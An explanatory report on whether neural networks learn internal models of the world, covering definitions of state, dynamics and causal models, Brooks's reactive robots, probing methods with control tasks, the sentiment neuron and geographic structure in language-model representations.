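# Whether machine learning systems in general learn models of the world

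## What is a model of the world in machine learning?

In machine learning, a model of the world is a structure inside a trained system that represents whatever produced the system's inputs. A chess program receives moves, which are made on a board, and a weather network receives temperatures and pressures, which are measured in the atmosphere. When researchers say that such a system has learned a model of the world, they mean that it has learned to represent the board or the atmosphere internally, as well as to process moves or readings. Most of them shorten the term to "world model" and use it loosely. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists some of the points they still dispute, including what such a model has to contain, how faithful it has to be and how to detect one.

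### How training works

The systems in question are almost all neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, or neurons, each of which holds a number. These numbers are the network's activations. In the first layer they are simply the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. In the last layer they are the output, and the layers in between hold intermediate results. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give a rule for getting from one layer to the next:

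$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose one neuron in a robot vacuum cleaner's network receives 0.9 from the bumper with a weight of 2, and 0.5 from the dirt sensor with a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.3. The sum is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.3, so the activation is 1.0. If the bumper touches nothing, the sum falls to −0.8 and the activation is zero. A person who watched this neuron might label it "obstacle", though no engineer gave it that label. Donner and colleagues warn that a network picks up patterns in the data, some of which people later recognise as features, rather than starting out with detectors for chosen features.

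A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, while the computer calculates its activations anew for each input. So the claim that a robot vacuum cleaner's network represents the robot's position means that some of the network's activations would have to change with that position.

Training sets the weights through a procedure called gradient descent. The designers choose a measure of error, run examples through the network, and calculate for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. They then shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat this many times. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach a low error, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out how it does.

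The source of the error depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. The designers might collect photographs of floors labelled "clean" or "dirty", or they might record a person steering the vacuum cleaner by remote control and train the network to output the same commands. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a network trained to copy demonstrations learns from situations the person got into, but once it controls the vacuum cleaner it has to cope with situations caused by its own mistakes.

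Training a network to predict the next step requires no labeled examples, because the correct answer is already in the data. The designers give the network a stretch of video from the robot's camera, hold back the next frame, and measure the error as the difference between the network's prediction and the real frame. Language models get most of their training the same way, by predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in human-written text.

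In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score instead of correct answers to copy. The system, which researchers call an agent, acts and receives a number called the reward. A cleaning robot's reward, for example, might increase with the dust it collects and decrease with each collision. Training adjusts the network so that the total reward tends to rise. The state is the actual condition of the environment, such as where the robot, the furniture and the dirt are. An observation is what the sensors deliver. An action is a command the agent can issue, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far.

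Observations usually contain less information than the state, which is the main reason a model of the world would be useful. When its camera is against a wall, the vacuum cleaner gets the same beige image in the hall as in the bedroom. The correct turn depends on which room it is in, so the network has to infer the room, presumably from earlier observations.

### A small-scale model

The idea that a thinker carries a model of the world is older than machine learning. The psychologist Kenneth Craik set it out in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge, by translating the situation into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into a statement about the bridge and the train. Craik noticed that some machines go through the same three steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor,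 for example, used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the water in a harbour would.

For Craik, a model is any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment. It does not have to look like the process, and the tide predictor looks nothing like a tide. He thought brains do something similar, and that this would be useful because an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out the alternatives in its head, pick the best, and react to a danger before it arrives.

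He also cautioned that a working model is an analogy, and that it must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates. This caution applies to all later work as well.

Early artificial intelligence researchers wrote models of the world by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a description of them that its programmer had designed. Such descriptions did not scale to messier settings, according to Quanta Magazine, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Brooks went on to co-found iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, which for years supported his view. It cleaned floors by moving more or less at random and changing direction when it met an obstacle or the top of a staircase. Interest in internal models returned with neural networks,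 which could build their own approximations from experience.

### What the vacuum cleaner would have inside it

Craik's small-scale model combines a representation of the current situation, a way to predict what an action would lead to, and some understanding of what causes what. Present-day usage also fails to separate these. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that researchers apply the same label to representations, predictors and causal models, though each term implies something different about the system. A vacuum cleaner, for example, could have any one of these without having all three.

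A **state representation** is internal activity from which the current condition of the environment can be read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with the same robot in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). The world is a real living room, which the network represents much more simply as the robot's position on a floor plan, and it calculates motor commands from that position. The network has a state representation if a simple calculation on its activations yields the robot's position, and perhaps which parts of the carpet it has already covered, even if it contains no drawing of the plan. With only this representation, the robot could tell the hall from the bedroom but could not predict where it will be in five seconds.

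To do that, it needs a **dynamics model**, which predicts how the environment will change, usually given an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this as $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$, where $f$ takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. Given "one metre from the sofa, facing it" and "forward for two seconds", the vacuum cleaner's dynamics model would return "touching the sofa". By feeding each prediction back in as the next starting state, the robot could compare two routes round the room without driving either, which is the use Craik had in mind. Small errors accumulate with each prediction, so long imagined routes are less reliable than short ones. Some dynamics models work directly on observations and predict the next camera frame from earlier ones. Others leave out the action and predict only what usually comes next.

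A **causal model** represents which things bring about which others, so it still holds when someone changes part of the environment from outside. A model that only predicts may not. Suppose the engineers train a dynamics model on a year of logs from a house where the owner sets the suction by hand. The owner picks high suction on rainy days, when people keep walking in with mud on their shoes, but the logs do not record the weather. In the logs, high suction goes with a dirtier floor an hour later, so the model learns to predict one from the other. Its predictions are correct as long as the owner chooses the setting. If the robot uses them to choose the setting itself, it will keep the suction low to keep the floor clean, even though high suction did not cause the dirt.

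In symbols, the network has learned $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and the action observed with it. The robot needs $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$, where *do* means that something outside sets the action, regardless of its usual causes. Kori and Russo explain when the two agree. The data must contain every relevant action in the states in question, and either the actions were random or nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its outcome. Otherwise the model is only a predictor. An agent that runs its own experiments is more likely to meet these conditions than a network that only learns from logs, though its sensors can also miss influences such as the weather.

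A good causal model would also need only partial revision after changes unrelated to the robot's commands. If the robot's owner lays a thicker carpet, the part that relates carpet to wheel speed has to change, but the part that relates closed doors to blocked passages can stay the same. Li and colleagues call this a "very strong" sense of the term and use a weaker one themselves, which requires only the representation of a state.

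In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a helpful way to distinguish these kinds of model, which comes from Jacob Andreas of MIT. Andreas sorts models by the questions they can answer. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be relative to Earth tomorrow. Working out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulation that includes gravity. Andreas describes a spectrum, so the match is imperfect, but a map is close to a state representation, an orrery to a dynamics model and the simulation to a causal model.

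### Models by design and models by accident

An explicit model of the world is a component that designers build to be a model. One example is the map in the Roomba 980, which iRobot introduced in September 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) describes how the robot's software compared successive camera images to build a map of the house and locate the robot on it. The map was a state representation that served only to make sure the robot had covered the floor, and it did not distinguish couches from ovens.

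In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent has an explicit dynamics model, which its designers either program or train from experience. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the usual approach as first obtaining the probabilities of moving from one state to another, then running a planning procedure over them to find a policy. Model-free methods learn the policy directly from experience, often together with an estimate of how much reward each situation is likely to lead to. Li and colleagues remark that there is "no mystery involved" about where the model is or how it got there when designers have trained a separate component to predict.

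The open question is about implicit models, which form inside a network trained for something else. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, trained only by reward. Once it has learned to clean the house well, its activations may encode a floor plan, because keeping track of its position helps it collect dust. Or it may have learned to follow walls and turn at corners, which covers most rooms tolerably well without a floor plan. "Model-free" means only that the designers did not build in a dynamics model, so a system described this way may or may not have learned one during training.

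The same uncertainty can arise with an explicit model. A network that predicts the next camera frame is a dynamics model by design, but its designers trained it to predict pixels accurately, and the position of a sofa in the scene may or may not be readable from its activations. Li and colleagues write that, under their definition, some well-known systems whose makers call them world models do not necessarily contain one. A system can therefore have a model of the world in one sense by design, while whether it has one in the other sense remains an open question.

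### Why good performance does not settle it

A system's performance alone does not show whether it has a model of the world. A network that correctly sorts nine out of ten pictures it has not seen before into dogs, bears and humans has clearly learned something, but its accuracy does not show what it has learned.

*The Vacuum World*, a programming notebook that accompanies Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, builds a vacuum cleaner for a world of two squares, each clean or dirty. One version looks up its whole history of sensor readings in a table to find its next action. Another uses only the current reading, cleaning the square if it is dirty and otherwise moving to the other square. The notebook also outlines a version with an internal state and some knowledge of "how the world works". In a world this small, a programmer could make all three issue identical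 commands at every step, so an observer who saw only the commands could not tell them apart.

Li and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe program that stores, in a table, every possible sequence of moves together with the resulting board. It would predict the next position perfectly, but they reasonably think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. If X takes the centre, O a corner and X an edge, the board is the same as if X had taken the edge first and the centre second, but the table stores these two sequences as unrelated entries. Corrupting one entry leaves the other unchanged, because no part of the program represents the centre square being occupied. The finished program does not use the rules of the game, although whoever filled in the table needed them.

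Some researchers prefer to define a model by behaviour, and on that view a table with no gaps might qualify. The view has some merit, because if no input could ever reveal a difference between the table and a model, it is unclear what the difference would be. But complete tables are practical only for small problems. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, which any computer can store. Even the two-square vacuum cleaner, with four possible readings at each step, could need more than a million entries for histories of ten steps. A complete table for chess or a real living room would be too large to build, so a network that does well at either must be using a more compact method.

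The economical thing to learn can be a shortcut rather than a model. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data without reflecting what produced the data. Mitchell gives the example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those it had trained on. Pictures in that collection that included a ruler were more likely to show a malignant lesion, and the network had picked up on the rulers. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not have revealed the problem, which shows only out of distribution, on inputs that differ from the training data in some relevant respect, such as photographs from a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole. Whether a system has learned a model matters in practice because a system with a suitable model has some chance of handling unfamiliar inputs, while one that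 relies on a shortcut like this has very little.

Poor performance doesn't show that a system lacks a model of the world, either. A robot vacuum cleaner could have an excellent floor plan but drive badly because of a worn wheel. It could also have a floor plan that it doesn't use to drive. Li and colleagues note that a network's activations can contain information that its later calculations don't use. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look inside the network, or change something there and watch the output.

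Any model they find may well be partial. The vacuum cleaner's plan might be accurate for the living room but useless for the kitchen, or it might give the chairs' positions but not their heights, and the network might fall back on following walls wherever the plan has gaps. The plan would still count as a model, since Zhu, like Craik, expects a model to capture only the properties that serve its purpose. It is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of system learn which kinds of model, and how completely, than to ask for a yes or no on whether machine learning systems learn models of the world.

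## Do researchers agree that trained systems learn models of the world?

Researchers agree in part. Hardly anyone disputes that designers can train an explicit model of an environment, or that a network's activations contain information about the environment that produced its data. Researchers agree less on whether a network trained for some other purpose learns to predict how its environment will change, and least on whether it learns what causes what.

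No poll appears to have asked machine learning researchers in general this question, so claims of a consensus rely on literature reviews, textbooks and statements by individual researchers. Large surveys of the field have mostly collected forecasts, and the most closely related polls, which cover understanding, are about language models. AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, produced the closest thing to a collective statement. Its panel of 24 experienced researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also drew on a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel saw significant gaps in causal reasoning and in interaction with the real world. The panel was judging what the systems of the time could do, which leaves open what they represented internally.

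Researchers can agree that AI systems need models of the world without agreeing that present systems have them. Quanta Magazine reports that Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, three of the most prominent people in the field, all think such models are essential, but a researcher can think so precisely because present systems seem to lack them. The leading laboratories also disagreed about how systems could acquire them. In 2025 Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, was betting that a model would form by itself in a network trained on enough video, 3D simulation and other data, while LeCun thought it would take a new kind of architecture.

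### Features that a network learns for itself

The least controversial part of the claim is that networks can find useful features in raw data, a process studied in representation learning. Before training a computer to recognise speech or objects, engineers used to spend much of their effort deciding by hand which quantities it should calculate. In networks with many layers, training determines which features each layer calculates, though it is harder to establish what those features represent.

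Many researchers still start from the view in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) that several "explanatory factors" together produce the data. In a robot vacuum cleaner's camera image, for example, the robot's position, the time of day and the lamp in the corner all affect the pixels. On this view, a good representation separates these factors, so later layers can use the robot's position whether the lamp is on or off.

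They also explained why such features would help a network. A method that stores a separate entry for each situation, like the tic-tac-toe table, needs a million entries to tell a million situations apart. Twenty on-or-off features can do the same job, because $k$ such features have $2^k$ combinations, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. What the network learns about one feature also carries over to other examples with that feature, even if they otherwise look quite different.

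Bengio and colleagues presented the link between good features and explanatory factors as a hypothesis, and most of their evidence was about performance. Networks had cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test of object recognition, from 26.1 to 15.3 per cent, and on one speech recognition test from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. A network could make such gains partly through shortcuts. Transfer learning, where engineers reuse features from one task in another, provided better evidence, because features that help with a second task are more likely to reflect something behind the data than features that help only with the first. Representation-learning methods won two transfer learning competitions in 2011.

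They also did not expect a network to find the right factors unaided. Their review lists assumptions that designers could build in, such as that successive observations usually show the same things, or that only a few factors matter for any one observation. Such assumptions give a learning system an inductive bias, which is a tendency to adopt one kind of pattern when the data fit several.

A factor can also be "explanatory" without being relevant to the task. The network that associated rulers with malignant skin lesions had found a real factor behind its photographs, since someone had put a ruler in the picture, but it was the wrong factor for a diagnosis. Researchers can therefore agree that networks learn features of whatever produced their data and still disagree about whether a given network relies on shortcuts. Explanatory factors also amount at most to a state representation, not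 a dynamics model.

### Brooks's dissent

Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that robots could mostly do without an internal one. His laboratory at MIT built a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices, picked up soda cans and carried them back to where it had started. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and the parts of its program that produced its behaviours did not communicate with each other. When the laser scanner found a can, the robot drove up to it and stopped, but no signal went to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and began to reach once they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. When its fingers were holding something, Herbert switched to rules for getting home, such as turning left after going south through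 a door.

The robot Herbert did not plan paths or build maps, though to a visitor it seemed to do both. Brooks warned that observers easily credit a system with more internal structure than it has, and this applies equally to trained networks.

Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* drew harsh criticism. A history of its reception with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes critics who traced the approach to sociologists who "reject the entire fabric of western science". Brooks protested that he had never ruled out all representation, and that there could be "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected a central description of everything, written in advance and consulted by every part of the program. Another robot from his laboratory, Toto, had a state representation in the sense used here, because it recorded landmarks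 as it wandered through offices and used the resulting map to find its way back to them.

Part of Brooks's complaint, that researchers did the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search", no longer applies, because a neural network learns its abstractions during training. But he also claimed that a system can behave competently by reacting to its sensor input, with little or no model of the world, and that claim still applies. If he is right, training may well produce a large collection of reactions instead of a model, because it rewards only the result.

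Probably the best reply came from the philosopher Andy Clark in 1999. He expected to find more inner models as tasks become "representation-hungry", meaning that they concern things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. Herbert could rely on its sensors because the can was right in front of it. A robot that has to report how many cans it passed in another room an hour ago can't sense the answer. On this view, the two sides are describing different tasks, and we should expect little modelling of the world wherever the current observation is enough to choose the right output.

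### Mounting evidence and an open problem

Two papers at the same machine learning conference in 2025 described the evidence differently. Richens, Abel and colleagues wrote in *General agents contain world models* that there is "mounting evidence" that model-free agents may learn implicit models. Zhang, Chen and Chen wrote in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that whether neural networks can learn models like those of humans is an "open problem", and that the findings so far are mixed.

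The two groups were not asking about the same thing. For Richens and colleagues, a model of the world is a dynamics model. If $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, then a model is any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays below a stated limit:

$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

They distinguish this from a representation of the state alone. They also concede that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely confirmed Brooks's view that explicit models are unnecessary.

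The "mounting evidence" for implicit models that Richens and colleagues described in 2025 is thinner than the phrase suggests, and it covers more than one kind of model. They cite a 2022 study led by Kenneth Li, which examined a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. That network is a sequence predictor, not an agent trained by reward, and elsewhere in the same paper they give the study as an example of the state-only sense of "world model", which they are not using. They also cite two papers on signs of planning, which bear more directly on dynamics. Their case doesn't depend on these citations, because they prove that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a dynamics model.

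Zhang and colleagues define a model as a recovery of hidden variables. Suppose the variables $z$, such as the robot's position and the state of the lamp, produce an observation $x = \psi(z)$. A network that turns $x$ into activations $\Phi(x)$ has learned the model if

$$\Phi(x) = T(z)$$

for some simple transformation $T$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. This is a state representation, and a demanding one, because the activations have to contain all the hidden variables. The definition also assumes that $\psi$ is invertible, meaning that the observation determines the state completely. A single camera frame of the beige wall does not, so $x$ would have to include earlier frames as well.

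The question is open in theory because many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well. Low error on the data therefore cannot guarantee that a network has learned the real ones, though Zhang and colleagues prove that a preference for simple functions can be enough to find them under certain conditions. They count studies that found interpretable features in networks as evidence for world models, and studies in which language models did much worse on unfamiliar tasks as evidence against. The second group bears only indirectly on their own definition, because a network could recover every hidden variable and still use them badly on unfamiliar tasks.

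Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes an agent trained by reward that raises the same difficulty. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Researchers trained an agent that seemed highly skilled at the game, but its performance collapsed when they shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice. Mitchell concludes that the agent had apparently not learned the concepts of paddle, ball and brick, and was reacting to particular patterns of pixels.

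The test showed that the agent's policy did not carry over to a slightly different game. It is weaker evidence about the agent's activations, since an agent could track the ball correctly and still choose the wrong moves for a paddle at an unfamiliar height. Still, anyone who thinks that reward alone tends to produce a usable model of a game has to explain why this agent's model was of so little use. Mitchell also sets a higher standard than either definition above. The models she considers important to human understanding are compressed, can be run as simulations and capture causal structure, so she can accept much of the evidence for state representations and remain unconvinced that trained systems learn such models.

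### What LeCun and Fei-Fei Li mean by the term

By 2026, even people who had built companies around world models were criticizing how the term was used. LeCun, who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, said on a podcast that "world model" was quickly becoming a buzzword, AP reported in June 2026. The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). She pointed out that people use it for a video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly.

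She sorts the systems by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to look at. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below. A simulator outputs the state, with geometry and physics accurate enough for an architect or a robot's training program to use. A planner outputs actions. In this report's terms, her simulator combines a state representation with a dynamics model, and her planner is a policy, which may or may not contain a model. She considers the simulator the most important because it could supply both the appearance of a scene and the consequences of an action. She expects all three to merge eventually.

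LeCun's definition excludes much of this. In *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) lists world simulators, digital twins and video generators among the things a model of the world should not be. He defines it as "a causal model" that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it (an action from outside, such as a robot pushing a cup) and predicts the outcome. He thinks the prediction should leave out most of the detail. If a vacuum cleaner is heading for a curtain, a video generator has to predict every fold of the cloth, whereas LeCun would have the network predict only an abstract description that shows the way is clear. His architecture, JEPA, is a network trained to predict its own internal representation of an outcome rather than the pixels.

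Part of this disagreement is about wording, because Fei-Fei Li's simulator does not have to get every pixel right either. They differ in substance on how the model's contents are chosen. Li wants explicit geometry that people and other programs can use, while LeCun wants training to determine which details to keep. An outsider can check the geometry directly, but researchers would have to examine the network's activations to find out what LeCun's abstract representation contains.

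LeCun and World Labs were also describing products. LeCun's slides present his company's approach as the way forward, and World Labs sells a system that generates explorable 3D scenes. Their definitions may still be right, but neither is a neutral report of how the field uses the term.

Disagreement over the definition of a world model is widespread. *Are there humans in world models* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a debate between "understanding the world" and "predicting the future" as the core of the definition. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that many reinforcement learning researchers define the term narrowly, as a learned rule for the next state plus a predictor of reward, while others expect a general simulator that can also answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. The survey describes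 the research as fragmented, with groups working in relative isolation. Because definitions differ, two researchers can disagree about whether a system has a model of the world even when they agree on every fact about the system.

### How far the agreement goes

The case for **explicit models** is the easiest to make because systems that have them already exist. Zidan and colleagues trace them back to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module predicted a controller's next inputs from its past inputs and actions. They also describe agents that practised entirely inside a learned simulation, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in several games without access to the rules. None of the critics discussed here denies that such components can learn to predict. The remaining disputes are about how quickly errors build up over long predictions, how well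 a model learned in simulation works in reality, and whether the component is worth including, which was Brooks's question.

Researchers agree nearly as strongly that **activations contain information about the environment**. Bengio and colleagues expected this in 2012, and Zhang and colleagues accept that there is evidence for it, though they call the larger problem open. But the claim is modest. A camera image already contains information about the robot's position, so it would be surprising if none of it remained in the next layer. Li and colleagues therefore add conditions to their definition to rule out a model that is "a trivial consequence" of the network's data or task. There is less agreement that networks typically build and use a state representation that goes beyond what the input already provides.

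Researchers are more divided on **implicit dynamics models**. Richens and colleagues think the evidence favours them, though they write that agents "may" learn such models. Mitchell's Breakout example counts against them, and Li and colleagues leave the effect of actions to future work. Brooks's objection is strongest here, because an agent that can observe its surroundings at every step has less need to predict them, and one that reacts well may earn as much reward as one that looks ahead. Whether a network learns to predict probably depends on what its training requires.

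Agreement is weakest on **causal models**. The AAAI panel saw gaps in causal reasoning, and Mitchell treats causal structure as what networks that rely on shortcuts lack. LeCun is more optimistic, and his slides state that models which take actions as input are causal models of the environment. Kori and Russo's conditions show that taking actions as input isn't enough, since the model trained on the suction logs did so and was still only a predictor. LeCun ends his lecture by asking whether his approach could provide a way to build "universal causal models" of any complex system.

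## How can one tell a learned model from a shortcut?

Researchers can test for a learned model by reading a network's activations, by altering them, or by changing the environment and watching how the system behaves. Each method can mislead, and people on both sides of the debate have at times been misled.

### Probes

Suppose engineers want to know whether a robot vacuum cleaner's network represents the robot's position. They run the robot around the house, and at each moment they record the activations of one layer together with the true position, which they measure with a camera on the ceiling. Then they train a probe to predict the position from the activations, leaving the network's own weights as they are. The simplest useful probe is linear:

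$$\hat{p} = Az + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $\hat{p}$ is the predicted position, and training chooses the numbers in $A$ and $b$. If the probe is accurate on recordings the engineers held back from its training, the position is readable from that layer.

Probe results can mislead because the probe is also trained. If a layer only passed on the camera image, a large enough probe with enough examples could learn to work out the position from the image, and the engineers would credit the network with an ability that only the probe had learned.

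Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe succeeds by memorising its labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

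A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have memorised most of its answers on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is given.

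These results favour simple probes, but a simple probe can miss information that the network contains. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a neural network was still the most accurate probe after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity. Researchers disagreed about a similar problem when probing the Othello network. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a property is absent, because the failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

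Another useful baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore showed almost no benefit from training. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on recognising individual words.

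*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. They are an imperfect correction because the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples then scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

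A control also has to match the shortcut that researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to separate a language model's successful intermediate states from its failed ones. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control labels therefore depended on position, and all 50 main probes still separated successes from failures at the same position.

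### A definition with conditions

Li and colleagues built these precautions into a definition. Let $W$ be the world, such as a real living room, and let $\alpha$ be the process of observation, such as a camera, which turns the world into the network's input $X$. The network calculates its output $Y$ in two stages. The function $f_1$ turns the input into activations $Z$, and $f_2$ turns the activations into the output. Finally, let $M$ be a simplified description of the world, such as a position on a floor plan, and let $\varphi_1$ be the rule that assigns the right description to each condition of the room. The network contains a model if there is a probe $g$ such that, for every condition $w$,

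$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

The equation means that photographing the room, running the network halfway and applying the probe gives the same answer as measuring the robot's position directly. Real networks satisfy it only approximately. Researchers have to choose both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because otherwise any calculation on the activations would count as a model of something.

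This defines a state representation, and it admits some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add three conditions.

A model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If each room had a different floor colour, for example, a linear probe might identify the room from the raw pixels. Finding the room in the activations would then reveal nothing about what the network had done. Researchers can test for this by training the same kind of probe on the input and comparing its accuracy with that of the probe on the activations.

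A model is *emergent* if no function as simple as the one that reads it from the activations can read it from the output. A network trained to report a robot's position will contain the position in its activations, but that model is not emergent because the position is also in the output. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A model is *causal* if the network uses it. The condition concerns some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. If $k$ extracts that aspect from the output, there must be a rule $\varphi_2$ that predicts it from the model alone:

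$$k(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

The word "causal" here describes processes inside the network. A robot could use its position to steer, and so meet the condition, without having a causal model of anything in the house. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the whole output, and they expect to find such models only in artificial tasks such as modular addition. They also allow for local models, which work only in some situations, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have local models at best.

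### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. They found a single unit whose value tracked whether the text was favourable or unfavourable. By applying a threshold to that unit, they sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88 per cent.

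In the definition's terms, the world contains the reviewers and their feelings, the input is the text, and the model is the writer's attitude. A human reader supplies $\varphi_1$ by labelling reviews, and the probe $g$ just reads the value of one unit.

Whether the network counts as having learned a model depends on the baseline. The strict equivalent of reading one unit is reading one character of the review, which won't reveal the writer's attitude. But a conventional classifier that used sequences of up to three words reached 91.87 per cent accuracy on the same film reviews. Condensing the evidence in a whole review into one number is an achievement, but the unit's accuracy is little evidence that it reflects more than the choice of words.

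The model does look emergent, because the network outputs probabilities for the next character, and these don't normally reveal the writer's attitude. Radford and colleagues think the network may have learned sentiment because sentiment helps predict what a reviewer will write next.

To test whether the network used the unit, they fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though some of the negative reviews contained favourable sentences. They suggest this may be because the training data contained over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They present random samples rather than a count, but the effect is clear. The model is still far from complete, because knowing that a review is negative isn't enough to predict its next character.

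Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how important the sentiment neuron was. When they trained classifiers on the network's activations without it, accuracy on one set of film-review sentences went from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the network, which shows that a striking unit need not be the only place where a network stores a piece of information. This doesn't contradict the earlier intervention, since Donnelly and Roegiest retrained a separate classifier and did not check what the network would write without the neuron.

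### Maps in the word counts

Counts of which words occur near each other in text already contain a rough map of the world. Researchers have read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of language models, but these coordinates may reflect the word counts rather than a map the networks learned.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Suppose words $i$ and $j$ name places at locations $x_i$ and $x_j$, and the probability of finding them near each other in text is

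$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the words' overall frequencies and $C$ depends only on the distance between the places. Karkada and colleagues proved that, if the places are evenly spaced on a grid that wraps around at its edges, word vectors calculated from such counts vary in smooth waves across the map. A linear probe can add these waves together to recover the coordinates. Real places are less tidy, but for the US states the predicted patterns roughly matched those in word vectors and in a language model.

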